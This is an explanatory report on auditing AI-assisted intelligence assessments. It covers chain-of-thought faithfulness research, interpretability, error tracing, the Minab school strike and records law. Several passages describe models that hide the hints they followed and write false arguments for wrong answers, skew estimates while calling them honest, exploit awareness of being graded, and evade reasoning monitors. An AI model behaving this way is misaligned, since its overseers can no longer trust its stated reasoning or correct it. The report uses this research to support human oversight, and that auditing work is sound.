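In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, multiple-choice questions, then asked each question again with a hint added. One hint said that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and another put the answer in what looked like the question's technical data. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the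 group that included hints telling the model it had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor should not take length as a sign of openness. Anthropic also trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning and so disclose more. Disclosure rose at first but leveled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. Instead, they often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer.

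Anthropic pointed out that the tests were contrived and that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. On a harder task, a model might need to work through its real reasons in the text. Weighing 40 conflicting reports could be such a task, so the missile draft's reasoning may be more informative than these rates suggest.

### What newer models disclose

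Later tests on more models found a much wider range of disclosure rates. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the same six types of hint on 498 questions. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models disclosed hints that came from their own previous answer least often, in 35.5% of cases.

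Much of this disclosure never reaches the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. An agency that keeps only the model's answers would lose most of what the model disclosed. An agency that rents a model may be unable to keep the full reasoning, because customers of the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models see only a summary of it.

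*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 project that used Redwood Research's automated research software, reran the test on 30 models and found that they still used such hints. Anthropic had reported that its newer models hardly did any more, which would have made the test useless. The GPT-5.6 models rarely disclosed the hints they followed. All 30 models disclosed a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after the project left out questions that the models sometimes got right without help. An auditor may therefore learn least about an influence when the model's answer looks correct and nobody is inclined to question it.

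These percentages are approximate because another model usually judges what counts as disclosure. The project couldn't reproduce Anthropic's results for R1, and in the same transcripts, an older judging model found much less disclosure than a newer one. Young reports that three ways of classifying one set of cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

In an intelligence pipeline, most influences arrive through a search rather than in the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether this affects what models disclose in their reasoning. They gave 15 open-weight models questions with a clue to the user's views, such as liberal or conservative politics, and put the same text either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool. When an answer followed the user's views, they checked whether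 the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. Every model recorded this less often when the clue came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The rate was also lower when the model had to infer the views from raw e-mails or notes instead of reading a summary.

Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in disclosure between clues in the user's message and clues from the tool for only seven of the 15 models, and in some cases only because the models disclosed clues in the user's message less. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. However, Gema and colleagues tested clues about what a user wanted to hear, and models may be more open about using ordinary evidence, since a good answer is supposed to mention it.

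In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested estimates much like the "likely" in the missile draft. They asked models for the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst within five years. The user mentioned considering an investment in a particular AI company, which should not affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude models' answers often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely that it had changed the estimate. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

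The researchers also asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. Its estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48 and 41 million before settling at 36 million, while its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. An unbiased model would favor the good cause about half the time. The most biased models did so in about 90% of their answers, and GPT-5.6 in 58%. Qwen and Gemini models often wrote openly that they were aiming to benefit the good cause.

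An estimate of 36 million spots is plausible, so nobody could have found the bias from one answer. Betley and colleagues had to compare many runs with the threshold reversed. An intelligence agency would have to do the same to find out whether its model understates the chance of war because it learned in training to prefer peace. The giraffe question is artificial, and many of the biases were small. The researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than its competitors.

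OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Forkast linked the less readable reasoning to "recurrent depth", a design in which the model repeats some of its internal processing without writing it out. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

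### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's output by examining its internal computation. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They built a substitute for parts of the model from simpler components, many of which responded to a recognizable idea, and mapped how the components affected one another. They checked the map by strengthening or suppressing some of the components in the real model.

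When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which did not match its computation.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the computation, and a person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. If the 40 reports given to the missile model average 500 words, the model processed 20,000 words before producing the word "likely". The auditor would also need a copy of the model's weights.

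A narrower question takes less work to answer. A researcher can train a small program, called a probe, to recognize one idea in a model's internal numbers and then run it on thousands of cases. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* used probes to show that some models reach an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if the question were still open. An auditor could use a probe to check whether the missile model had reached "likely" before its reasoning discussed the alternatives.

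Developers already look inside their models for thoughts that the models don't write down. The software firm Digital Applied (2026) summarized an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, involving coding exercises in which the model had a good opportunity to game the grading. In about 24% of these training episodes, interpretability tools found signs that the model was aware of being graded, which it almost never wrote down. In 6%, it actively exploited that awareness. In real use, the signs appeared in only about 3% of cases. These percentages measure how often the tools detected one idea, but not how often they missed it or could explain a decision.

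### Three meanings of "irreducible"

Critics sometimes call the opacity of learned models irreducible. They may mean that nobody has explained the models yet, that explaining them would take too much work, or that no short explanation could be complete. The evidence for these claims differs.

Researchers have explained parts of what a large model does, but not yet most of it. This kind of opacity is shrinking, so it is not a good reason to call the problem permanent.

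The evidence on how much expert time this takes is stronger. An agency can't have experts spend hours on every few dozen words a model reads. It might partially investigate one estimate on which a war depends, but not every daily report. The time required may fall if researchers automate more of the work.

Some decisions have no short, complete explanation because there are far more possible decision rules than short explanations. Each of the 40 reports can be in or out of the file, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible files. A rule that labels every file "likely" or "not likely" makes about 1.1 trillion choices, so there are about 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion such rules. A 500-word explanation takes up about 24,000 bits, so there are at most about 2 to the power of 24,000 such explanations. Almost all the rules therefore have no complete explanation of that length.

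But a trained model doesn't follow a rule picked at random. It might write "likely" whenever a report says crews have loaded the missiles, and one sentence would explain that. The count shows that a complete short explanation can be impossible, but it doesn't show that this model lacks one. The count also applies to people, who may weigh 40 reports in ways they couldn't fully describe in 500 words.

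The evidence therefore suggests that today's models are largely unexplained and take a lot of work to explain, but it doesn't show that their judgments can't be usefully explained. An auditor can measure how much a short explanation leaves out by using it to predict what the model will do with altered files. If the sentence about loaded missiles predicts the judgment for 90 of 100 altered files, the auditor knows that it is useful and roughly how often it fails. The test has to include files quite unlike the original, because a simple explanation that works for one case may fail for others.

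### Is it fair to ask more of a machine?

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) questioned whether people should demand more transparency from algorithms than from one another. Vaassen summarizes their argument with the example of a hiring committee. The committee may say that a candidate's references were unconvincing, and nobody asks what happened in its members' brains. According to the argument, if that explanation is enough from people, a similar one should be enough from an algorithm. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue instead that a double standard is justified.

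Intelligence work partly supports Zerilli and colleagues. The Iraq investigators asked analysts what they had believed, and learned that Curveball's reports had influenced even the judgments on chemical weapons. They didn't need to know how the analysts' brains worked. Experiments on introspection also give good reason to doubt that people know what influenced their judgments, so the standard set by human analysts is not very high.

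But the investigators could rely on those answers partly for reasons that don't apply to a model. An analyst remembers doing the work, including conversations that nobody recorded. When an auditor questions a model months later, it has only the text the auditor loads back into it. Investigators also have long experience of how people go wrong, for instance by defending an old judgment or giving in to a superior. They have much less experience with a program that revises an estimate four times to help a good cause while describing its answers as honest.

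Analysts also have a reason to tell an inspector the truth, because they may lose a security clearance or a job if they lie. Developers can retrain a model, which changes its later behavior but doesn't make its earlier explanation more reliable. But the threat of punishment can also make people less honest, as it probably did at the CIA when analysts who wanted to admit the Curveball mistake lost their jobs. A model has no career to protect, and an auditor can question it hundreds of times.

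For these reasons, it makes sense to treat a model's explanation more skeptically than an analyst's and to demand tests that nobody could run on a person. An agency may also use one model for hundreds of assessments, so a single recurring flaw could affect them all. But requiring a complete account of the internal computation would be unreasonable, since neither models nor people could meet that standard.

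The stricter standard doesn't require a separate system for challenging decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyzed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles and found that they generally treated challenges to an algorithm's decision as needing the same processes as challenges to a person's. In an intelligence agency, a named official would still have to defend the assessment. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), based on interviews with six defense intelligence analysts, found that analysts must be able to explain the evidence for a claim and why they reached their decision. An analyst who keeps the model's "likely" should have to do the same, without substituting the model's reasoning for their own.

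### Which explanation each reader needs

The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British research center, treats an explanation as something two people work out together by agreeing on which features of a situation matter and why. CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis* distinguishes three levels of relevance. A cluster is a group of features that usually occur together, a belief gives a reason why they do, and a policy connects the belief to an action.

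In the missile example, fuel trucks, canceled leave and loaded missiles form a cluster. The belief might be that the state is preparing to move, since missiles on the road need fuel and crews. The policy might be to warn the president and point a satellite at the base. A model can recognize the cluster without a reason to prefer this belief over another. For example, a routine exercise would produce most of the same features.

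CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* warns that people fill the gaps in an AI system's explanation with their own hunches and expectations. Showing them the features the system used doesn't necessarily help. CREST's *AI and System Developers* says people are good at inventing a story to fit any set of features, especially a story they already believe. An analyst who expects a move may see "fuel trucks" at the top of the list and conclude that the model's judgment supports their theory.

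Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, argue that readers should be able to challenge an explanation, for example by disputing the features it uses or asking what would happen if one were absent. They also describe an experiment in which people managed road traffic with a computer's advice. Participants often treated the advice as something to confirm, and a common error was failing to notice that the computer had misread a graph. This is a particular danger when a system is right more than 80% of the time but not always, because users have to check its advice closely to catch the mistakes.

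Baber and colleagues also expect an analyst, the person who manages the collection of data and the manager whom the analyst briefs to need different explanations. The needs of decision-makers concerned the British government enough that its Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) on how to present intelligence produced with AI to them. For the missile draft, the readers' needs might look like this:

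| Reader | What the reader has to decide | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether to keep "likely" | The passages behind each claim, and how the draft changes if one of them is false |
| Manager | Whether to approve the draft, and what to collect next | The claims that the judgment depends on most, and how reliable the pipeline has been on similar questions |
| Decision-maker | Whether to act | The main evidence and its greatest weakness in a few sentences, with a note that a model drafted the judgment |
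| Inspector | Whether the agency worked properly | The prompts, reasoning text, edits and test results, including what the tests could not settle |

The decision-maker would gain little from a map of the model's internal components. The inspector would need much more than a few sentences, because a short summary could leave out the problem the inspection is meant to find.

### Why the model chose "likely"

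The auditor of the missile draft already knows that 84% of the drafts call a move "likely" with the officer's three reports and 37% without them. Suppose the model's written reasoning gives the fuel trucks as its main reason and never mentions the officer's claim about loaded missiles. The auditor removes every report about the trucks, and 81% of the drafts still call the move "likely". Since the truck reports made little measurable difference and the officer's unmentioned claim made a large one, the auditor can report, without looking inside the model, that the stated reasoning was incomplete.

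The auditor can't be sure that the officer's reports caused this draft to use the word "likely". Of every 100 drafts written with the reports, 84 use it, and about 37 would probably have done so anyway. If the reports never kept a draft from using the word, they changed the judgment in the other 47, or 56% of the 84. Nothing in the text shows whether this draft is one of those 47. Rerunning the model without the reports but with the same seed wouldn't reliably show this either, because the same random draws can select different words once the file changes.

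If many drafts use "likely" even when the model receives no reports, the auditor can reword the prompt and measure the effect. If the pattern remains, the auditor can report that the model tends to predict a move, but probably can't identify the articles or books that produced this tendency.

The auditor can still look for the assumption that linked the officer's claim to a move, for example by changing his reports to say that crews loaded the missiles for an annual exercise. If the model's probability falls from "likely" to about 40%, its judgment depended on why the crews had loaded them. If the probability stays near 80%, the judgment rests on the assumption that loaded missiles are a sign of a move whatever the stated purpose. The auditor can then write down that linchpin assumption, although it appears nowhere in the draft or the model's reasoning, and ask the analyst who approved the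 draft to defend it.

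## Locating the error after an assessment fails

Suppose the ten days pass and the missiles don't move. That alone isn't evidence of a mistake, because many events that analysts correctly call "likely" never happen. But new satellite images then show that the missiles never left their bunkers. The assessment stated that crews had loaded them onto trucks, so the auditor now has a false statement to trace.

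### Working back from a false statement

The auditor starts by establishing when the judgment was made, for example 6 p.m. on June 3, when a manager approved the text. Anything that came later can't explain the mistake. The auditor needs to know when each report reached the agency and when someone working on the assessment first opened it. If an ally's warning about the army officer arrived on June 1 and sat unread in another office, the agency had the warning but the author hadn't seen it. The auditor also has to set aside the new satellite images, because they make every earlier doubt about the officer seem more serious than it did at the time.

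Investigators next need to establish what information was available to each person and program at that moment. They use the stored collection, prompts and settings for the software, and drafts, messages and access rights for the people, with interviews where those records are incomplete.

The auditor traces the false statement back from the published sentence through the analyst's edit, the model's draft, the summary behind the draft, and the translation to the original report. At each step, the auditor compares the output with its input. The first error is at the earliest step where the output contains the claim but the input doesn't support it.

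If the officer said that crews had loaded the missiles, and every later step passed this on correctly, the source was bad. If he said only that crews were ready to load them, and a program summarized this as "have loaded", the pipeline made a bad inference from an accurate report. The approval may also have been bad, for instance if the manager signed without opening a notice in the file that the officer had lied before.

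The same assessment can have a bad source, a bad summary and a manager who signed it without reading it, and each fault needs its own repair. If the source was bad, the agency has to find every assessment that cites him. If the summary was bad, it has to recheck everything that program summarized, including reports from honest sources. Neither repair helps if managers sign assessments without reading them.

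The auditor can also test whether the mistake affected the judgment by correcting it and rerunning the later steps. If the summary now reads "ready to load" and most drafts still call a move "likely", the judgment didn't depend on the mistake.

### How well software finds the faulty step

A long AI pipeline can produce more records than a person can comfortably read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for errors. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Their dataset, Who&When, marks the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. They then tested how well language models could find both by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing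 the half that seemed to contain the error.

The best method identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases, but the step where the error occurred in only 14.2%. An auditor who relied on it to find that step would check the wrong one about six times in seven. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Zhang and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which are now old. Current models would very probably score higher.

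Part of the difficulty would remain even with a better model. An early mistake often looks reasonable until something later goes wrong, and deciding which step was decisive means guessing what would have happened if that step had been different. Errors in the search also accumulate. Finding one step among 50 by repeatedly halving the list of steps takes at most six choices, but if each choice is right 90% of the time, all six are right only a little more than half the time.

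An agency that has stored its pipeline can test a suspected step by correcting it and rerunning what follows. At 200 runs per step, testing all 50 steps in a pipeline would take 10,000 runs, while testing a shortlist of five would take 1,000. Software that produces such a shortlist may therefore save a lot of work even if it can't identify the exact step.

VeriTrail, a method that Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft Research published in 2025, helps locate where an unsupported claim entered the text. It represents the pipeline as a network that links each summary or note to the texts used to produce it. A language model takes one claim from the final output, picks out the relevant sentences one step back, and checks whether they fully support the claim. It then repeats the check on the texts behind those sentences until it reaches the original documents or fails to find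 support several times in a row. The auditor can follow the resulting trail of sentences from a supported claim back to its source. When a claim is unsupported, the point where support runs out suggests which step introduced it.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on summaries of whole novels and on answers drawn from collections of news articles. It found unsupported claims more reliably than the methods they compared it with. Knowing where an error occurred helps an agency decide what to repair first. Judging by the error rates that Hirsch and colleagues measured, the first repair in Nvidia's AI-Q would be to the program that summarized search results.

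This kind of tracing can show where "have loaded" replaced "ready to load". Like a citation checker, it can't expose a lie in the officer's original report, and it doesn't explain why the model inferred from loaded missiles that a move was "likely".

### How gaps accumulate

These methods also need a complete record, which is hard to get from a long pipeline. If each step has a probability *p* of leaving a full record, and the steps are independent, a run of *n* steps has a complete record with probability *p*ⁿ. For 50 steps at 98% each, only about 36% of runs have a complete record. To raise that to 90%, the agency would need to record each step fully 99.8% of the time. With 500 steps at 98%, only about one run in 24,000 would be complete.

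Real gaps are not independent. If the logging software crashes, it may lose ten steps of one run and none of the next, which leaves more runs complete than the formula predicts. The auditor also needs only the steps that led to the false statement. If there were eight, the chance that all eight have full records is 0.98⁸, or 85%. If one is missing, the auditor can still compare the texts on either side of the gap. If "have loaded" appears only after the gap, the mistake happened inside it, although the auditor may not learn how.

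Gaps are especially likely where one system passes work to another or to a person. Press reports describe such a gap as one cause of a strike that killed more than a hundred children.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Military targeting also depends on short assessments, such as an entry in a target database stating that a building has a military use. Commanders may attack the building on that basis. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. According to the newsletter writer Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, UN investigators later counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

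Named officials have confirmed very little. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, conceded on May 19 that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump said old intelligence or a mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN's mission found "reasonable grounds" in September to believe that the United States had committed war crimes. In the school's case, the crime was launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, and it cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

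Outsiders can use satellite images to check how the site changed. In 2013 the school building was part of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016, according to the online law journal Just Security, a fence separated the school from the base, the watchtowers were gone, and the school had gained three public entrances and a sports field. The school also had a web presence for years. Even so, the data that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave CENTCOM still labeled the building as military.

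The explanation of how the old label survived comes mostly from unnamed sources. In March, two sources briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN that CENTCOM had created the coordinates from outdated DIA information (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). DIA declined to comment because of the investigation. The New York Times (2026) reported similar information and added that Iran's navy, whose base was next to the school, had historically not been a top priority for DIA. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the preliminary finding with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting.

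The Los Angeles Times then reported that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

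In July, CNN reported that officers had also received automated warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and three sources said that senior commanders had bypassed them. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In a later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen quotes two of the sources as saying that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

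The New Arab and Common Dreams both retell CNN's story about the warnings, so the three articles count as one source. A CNN source also said that a surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the school but that its findings never reached the database. This may refer to the 2019 note or to a separate missed chance. Kaine (2026), a letter from Senator Tim Kaine to the defense secretary, also mentions the analyst's concerns but attributes them to public reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

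The official inquiry could settle these points. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military opened a formal investigation in March and expected it to take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted findings in April, and CENTCOM then held on to them. A US official told Cohen that the case needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Cohen's other sources said the military had never ordered the detailed intelligence review, usually done by DIA, that almost always follows a notable strike. The US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review.

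Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon still had not released them at the end of that month, according to Alaska Native News' *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School* (2026), and there is no sign that it has since.

### Which mistake was decisive?

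If the press reports are right, the fault-finding procedure gives several answers for Minab:

| When | What reportedly went wrong | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| By 2016 | The school separated from the base, but its entry did not change | Source out of date |
| 2019 | An analyst's note stayed in an unconnected tool | Correction never delivered |
| In later reviews | Reviewers left the military label in place | Bad inference |
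| Before the strike | Commanders bypassed warnings that the data were old | Bad approval |
| Before the strike | CENTCOM officers set coordinates without checking that the data were current | Missing check |

Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the earliest one, the failure to update the entry by 2016. Identifying that error helps with repairing the database but is a poor guide to responsibility, because whoever missed the change in 2016 wasn't approving an attack, while the commanders of 2026 were, and reportedly had a warning. An auditor should therefore list every point at which someone could have stopped the error, with what that person knew and had the power to do.

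The later reviews need particular care. If each reviewer started from the existing entry, the five reviews gave no more evidence than one, much like the army officer's three reports. The file would still have shown that the military had confirmed the target repeatedly.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) focuses on the end of the sequence, arguing that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI program Project Maven, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence. Target vetting is an optional step for this purpose, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM used it for the school.

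### What part AI played

The American campaign against Iran relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also suggested which unit should strike a target and how. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for civilian deaths in the war.

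Accounts of what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven differ. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Investigators looked into whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake, according to the same article, but their answer is not public.

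The best available evidence points to human error. For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) spoke to former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that people choose in advance, and had probably been on a list compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. But these sources were describing how targeting normally works, and some may have had reasons to defend the technology.

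Even if no AI system chose the school, AI may have left people less time to check it. Spending 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, so reviewing them all within 24 hours would require 21 people working around the clock. Albergotti describes a similar worry that, as software compiles targets faster, reviewers may fall behind or give in to pressure to approve them.

Maven's logs might show when the school's entry appeared on a screen, whether software ranked it, who opened it and whether an alert appeared beside it. With that record, investigators could tell whether the AI system passed on an old mistake, made it more prominent or had nothing to do with it.

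### Records that people read in time

The 2019 note did nothing to protect the children in the school, but it was a good record. It identified the right site seven years before the strike, and somebody could still find it afterward. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

Investigators can assign blame from a record as long as it is complete and survives. To prevent harm, the same information has to reach a particular person before a particular decision, in a form that makes that person stop. An agency can keep excellent records and still fail to do this. According to Cohen's sources, this failure continued at CENTCOM after the strike, when it let only a handful of officers see the investigation's interviews, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

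The automated warnings apparently arrived in time, but commanders bypassed them. They may have done so for a bad reason that seemed good, namely that most of the warnings were false alarms. For example, if 600 entries on a list of 1,000 targets carried an "old data" warning and six of those 600 were now civilian buildings, a commander who ignored every warning would be right 594 times out of 600. Taking every warning seriously would mean rechecking 600 sites in a hurry.

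A more selective warning would be harder to dismiss. The Los Angeles Times reported that some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. In the imaginary list, such a comparison might flag 15 entries, including five of the six real mistakes. Reviewers could examine all 15 before the strikes, but the sixth mistake would still get through. The comparison could well have worked in Minab, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters reporting that Albergotti cites.

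If a commander overrides a warning, the software can require a name and a reason before it continues. Investigators would then know who approved the risk, and the commander would have to think about it at least briefly.

### Whether reviewers open the sources

A person can also receive the right record and not look at it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' web browsing, people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a link in it in only 1% of visits. Most of these people were looking something up for themselves and had no duty to check the summary, so a reviewer in an intelligence agency should check sources far more often.

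Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. The gauges were accurate throughout, so the students with the aid had the information they needed to notice the event.

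In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable. An introductory course could therefore make an agency's reviewers trust the software more than they should.

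Neither experiment involved intelligence officers reading a fluent draft with citations, and no agency has published figures on how often its reviewers open the sources. Deference doesn't require fluent text either. At Minab, people reportedly relied on a label in a database from the 1980s, and the CIA's analysts trusted Curveball without any prompting from software.

An agency could measure the problem in its own offices. Access logs would show whether a reviewer opened a cited report and for how long, though an open report may have gone unread. A better test is to plant known errors in drafts, see how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before publication. If reviewers catch 9 of 20 planted errors, the agency can estimate that they find about 45% of errors of that kind, with a margin of 22 points either way. It can then check the access logs for the 11 they missed, to see whether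 reviewers never opened the cited report or opened it and believed the draft anyway.

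## Controlling who can read, keep and use the records

The agency in the missile example can plant errors in drafts and study its access logs because it owns the logs and decides who opens them. An inspector or a congressional committee doesn't have that control. By the time either asks about the assessment, a vendor may hold the only copy of the record, or the agency may have lawfully destroyed it.

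### Who holds the logs, and for how long

If the analyst drafted with a model hosted by a vendor, the prompts and outputs may exist only on the vendor's servers. Unless the agency copied them into its own system, an auditor depends on the vendor's willingness to search for them and on the contract's deletion schedule.

American records law doesn't close this gap. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, but it doesn't treat everything they produce as a record. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo of August 21, 2026, says that using an AI system does not in itself create a record. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency did with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system. Chats that sit on a vendor's platform may not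 be records, because the agency has not necessarily "received" them.

Applied to the missile draft, the memo would probably give these results:

| Material | Likely status | What the agency may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Early queries that the analyst never used or shared | Not a record | Delete it at any time |
| The prompt for the draft, saved in an agency system and used for official business | Record | Delete it only under an approved schedule |
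| The model's first draft, saved there and used to write the final text | "Intermediary" record | Delete it once the next record exists |
| A log of everything employees do on the AI platform | Not a record merely because the agency keeps it | Delete it, unless the agency has used it for business such as an investigation |
| A commercial model that the agency has not significantly modified | Not a record | Let the vendor retire it |
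| The finished assessment | Record | Keep it as long as any other assessment of its kind |

An agency could therefore destroy the draft that said "roughly even chance" as soon as it had saved the analyst's version with "likely", and the auditor would lose the evidence of who chose the word. The rule on logs can take effect too late, because a log becomes a record when the agency captures it for an investigation, which may begin years after the first mistake, as it did after the Minab strike. Some products also let users switch the log off. Even an agency that follows the memo exactly may be unable to generate the draft again, because it has no duty to preserve a commercial model.

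The memo sets a minimum, and parts of it support keeping more records. Agencies' policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress and document how officials reach decisions. For example, the National Archives suggests that an agency might require staff who answer freedom-of-information requests to keep the prompts they used to search its files, in case they later have to describe the search under oath. The same reasoning applies to the search that cut 2,000 missile reports to 40.

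Other bodies define AI records more broadly. U.S. Army guidance (2025) makes AI system owners responsible for capturing the records their systems generate, and covers all user interactions, including prompts. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* lists prompts, parameters, outputs and training datasets among the types of AI record. Intelligence agencies also have their own rules, including Directive 505 on AI.

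### Clearances and tampering

A log that stores everything the model received contains the text of all 40 reports, so it is as secret as the most secret of them. An inspector without clearance for the army officer's reports can't open the full log. The agency could black out those passages, but then the inspector couldn't see whether "ready to load" had become "have loaded".

A cleared colleague could run the source-removal test and give the inspector only the result, which doesn't identify the officer. The inspector would still have to trust that the colleague removed the right reports.

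Clearance is of little use if officials stop sharing intelligence, because a committee that never receives an assessment has no reason to ask for its log. In *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter said that the sharing of intelligence on Iran and other threats with Congress and across the government had slowed and at times stopped.

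An auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the record. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) has a part on the unlawful alteration and destruction of records, but many logs don't legally count as records. Software can protect logs more directly with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a text. Changing one letter of the text produces a different hash. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who alters entry 12 also has to rewrite entry 13 and every later entry to hide the change.

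Whoever controls the whole log can do that rewriting in seconds, so the agency should regularly send the newest hash to someone outside its control. The recipient needs no clearance for the sources, because the hash doesn't disclose the text. An auditor can later recalculate the chain and compare the result with the hash that was sent. If they match, nobody has altered the entries made before it was sent. The log may still be incomplete, because an analyst who switched logging off or telephoned a colleague left no entry.

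### Who may order an audit

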